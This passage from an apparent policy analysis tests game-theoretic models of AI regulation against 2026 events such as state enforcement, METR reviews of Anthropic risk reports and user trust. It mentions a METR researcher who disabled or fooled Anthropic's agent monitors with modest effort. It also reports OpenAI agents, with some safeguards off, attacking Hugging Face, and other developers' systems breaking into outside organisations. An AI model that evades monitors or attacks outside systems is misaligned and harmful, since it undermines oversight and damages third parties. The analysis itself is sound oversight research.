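Regulators have nevertheless become more active. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining its powers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). California opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November, New York's attorney general announced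 a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

Legal duty explains some of this activity, and politics may explain more. The attorneys general of California and New York are elected, and a prominent case against a technology company can win votes. This incentive is closer to the catch reward than to adoption income because it depends on having a violation to pursue. Enforcement may therefore weaken after a few years with few violations, but these laws are too new for anyone to have observed this.

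### What users can see

Discerning users need to be able to tell an enforcing regulator from a lax one. Lawsuits and subpoenas are public and give the clearest signal available, but most routine regulatory work is not public. The text of California's SB 53 exempts incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised annual reports of incidents, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety.

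New York will publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements, but users will not be able to tell from it whether anyone has checked the statements. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposed a secure channel through which states could share their confidential safety reports. That would help regulators catch violations, but users still would not see the reports.

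In the model, even a fairly inaccurate record can sustain enforcement. But a year without public cases could mean either that every developer complied or that nobody checked, and users can't learn anything from the record if they can't distinguish the two.

The Carnegie Council's *If “trust is a must,” three practical things* (2022) reports research in which citizens trusted governance most when they could see authorities penalising organisations and publishing breaches. It also warns that companies often treat even large fines as a cost of doing business. The research was about trust in general, so it does not show that people would stop using a product because its regulator was inactive.

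Users can learn more about developers than about regulators, mostly because some developers let outsiders examine their reports and systems. In March 2026, METR (2026) published a review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, after seeing an unredacted version. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticised another Anthropic report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. A METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents, and disabled or fooled it with modest effort. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), current models would still find this very hard, because monitors that could read their planning would catch them almost immediately.

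In November, METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that it understated how much the company's AI progress was accelerating. By publishing that conclusion, METR acted like the investigating commentators in the model by Balabanova and colleagues. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) noted with approval that Anthropic had volunteered much of the underlying information.

The models leave out the developer's control over what investigators see. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask its outside assessors to delay publication. Redactions need not matter much. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that it had left out nothing important to its conclusions except where the report said so.

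Limits on what outside investigators may examine can matter more than redactions to their report. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated OpenAI's agents after the July attack. Mission Local reported that they could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May, and that they agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or its response. Under such limits, even an accurate report can leave users unable to judge whether the developer was careless.

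### Did users leave after the incidents?

A fall in use after July 2026 would suggest that users respond to news about safety. Researchers would need weekly figures for each product's use or sales to measure a fall, but developers usually release only occasional totals. Without weekly figures, the incidents do not provide good evidence about whether users respond.

Even a complete series would be hard to interpret. OpenAI released new models by mid-September, which may have attracted users while the attack put others off. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own systems had broken into outside organisations, so a worried customer could not simply switch to a developer with a clean record. State lawsuits over chatbots and children also brought OpenAI bad publicity, and new EU transparency rules took effect in August.

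The July attack is also a weak test of the evolutionary models because it harmed another company, not ChatGPT users. The agents were running in an internal evaluation, partly on an unreleased model and with some of the usual safeguards switched off. In the evolutionary models, users abandon unsafe AI because it harms them, so ChatGPT users would have had little reason to leave even if they had known every detail of the attack.

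Conditional trust needs a different test, where the regulator changes and the product stays the same. New York's RAISE Act may provide one. From January 2027, the state will have registration, incident reporting and a dedicated enforcement unit, while some neighbouring states will not, and people on both sides of the border will mostly use the same AI systems. If adoption rose faster in New York, especially among people who knew of the law, that would be some evidence that users trust conditionally. The effect would probably be small, because most people don't know of any AI law.

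### How well the models fit

The strongest support for the models comes from the direction of real incentives. State fines are small compared with plausible safety costs, detection is unreliable and people keep using AI that they distrust. Under those conditions, the basic game ends with users adopting unsafe AI under lax regulators. In the summer of 2026, the Future of Life Institute warned that many leading developers were quietly retreating from their safety commitments, according to KQED. Enforcement then increased after a high-profile violation, as it does in the cycle that appears when regulators are rewarded for catching unsafe developers.

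Regulators also copy one another, which is the models' least intuitive assumption about them. Ziosi wrote that California's SB 53 inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. New York adopted California's revenue threshold and its lower fines.

This evidence is suggestive, but simpler theories explain most of it. Anyone who compares a small, unlikely fine with a large saving would predict weak compliance without a model of populations or copying. New York's legislators did copy the wording of a law, but there is no sign that they did so because California's regulators had higher payoffs, or that any regulator has copied another's level of effort.

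The case against the models is stronger when there are few regulators. Suppose one of three regulators becomes lax, which raises its payoff by 0.5. With the usual strength of selection, the chance that the other two end up copying it is 35%. If instead one regulator enforces and the other two are lax, the chance that they end up copying the enforcer is 32%, even though its payoff is 0.5 lower. In a population of 100, a takeover by lax regulators was about 140 times more likely than the reverse. With only three regulators, payoffs hardly affect the result, which depends on particular officials, court rulings and elections.

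There are not many more developers. The Future of Life Institute's assessment covers nine leading companies. The simulations showed that with about that many developers, unsafe development can often take over by chance even when it earns less. With so few competitors, firms are also likely to plan around one another's moves instead of waiting to see who earns most.

The models' random meetings between developers and regulators also match real AI regulation poorly. A large developer faces California, New York and the EU at the same time, so it must still deal with the others if one is lax. This could make safety easier to sustain than in the models, because a single strict regulator of a large market can influence a product sold everywhere. Having one strict regulator also tempts the others to save money by relying on it.

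Finally, the models fix the fine in advance, whereas real developers help decide it. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI opposed the bill, then asked California to strengthen it after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI may have wanted rules that also bound its rivals, or it may have hoped to repair its reputation, but the models' payoff table includes neither motive.
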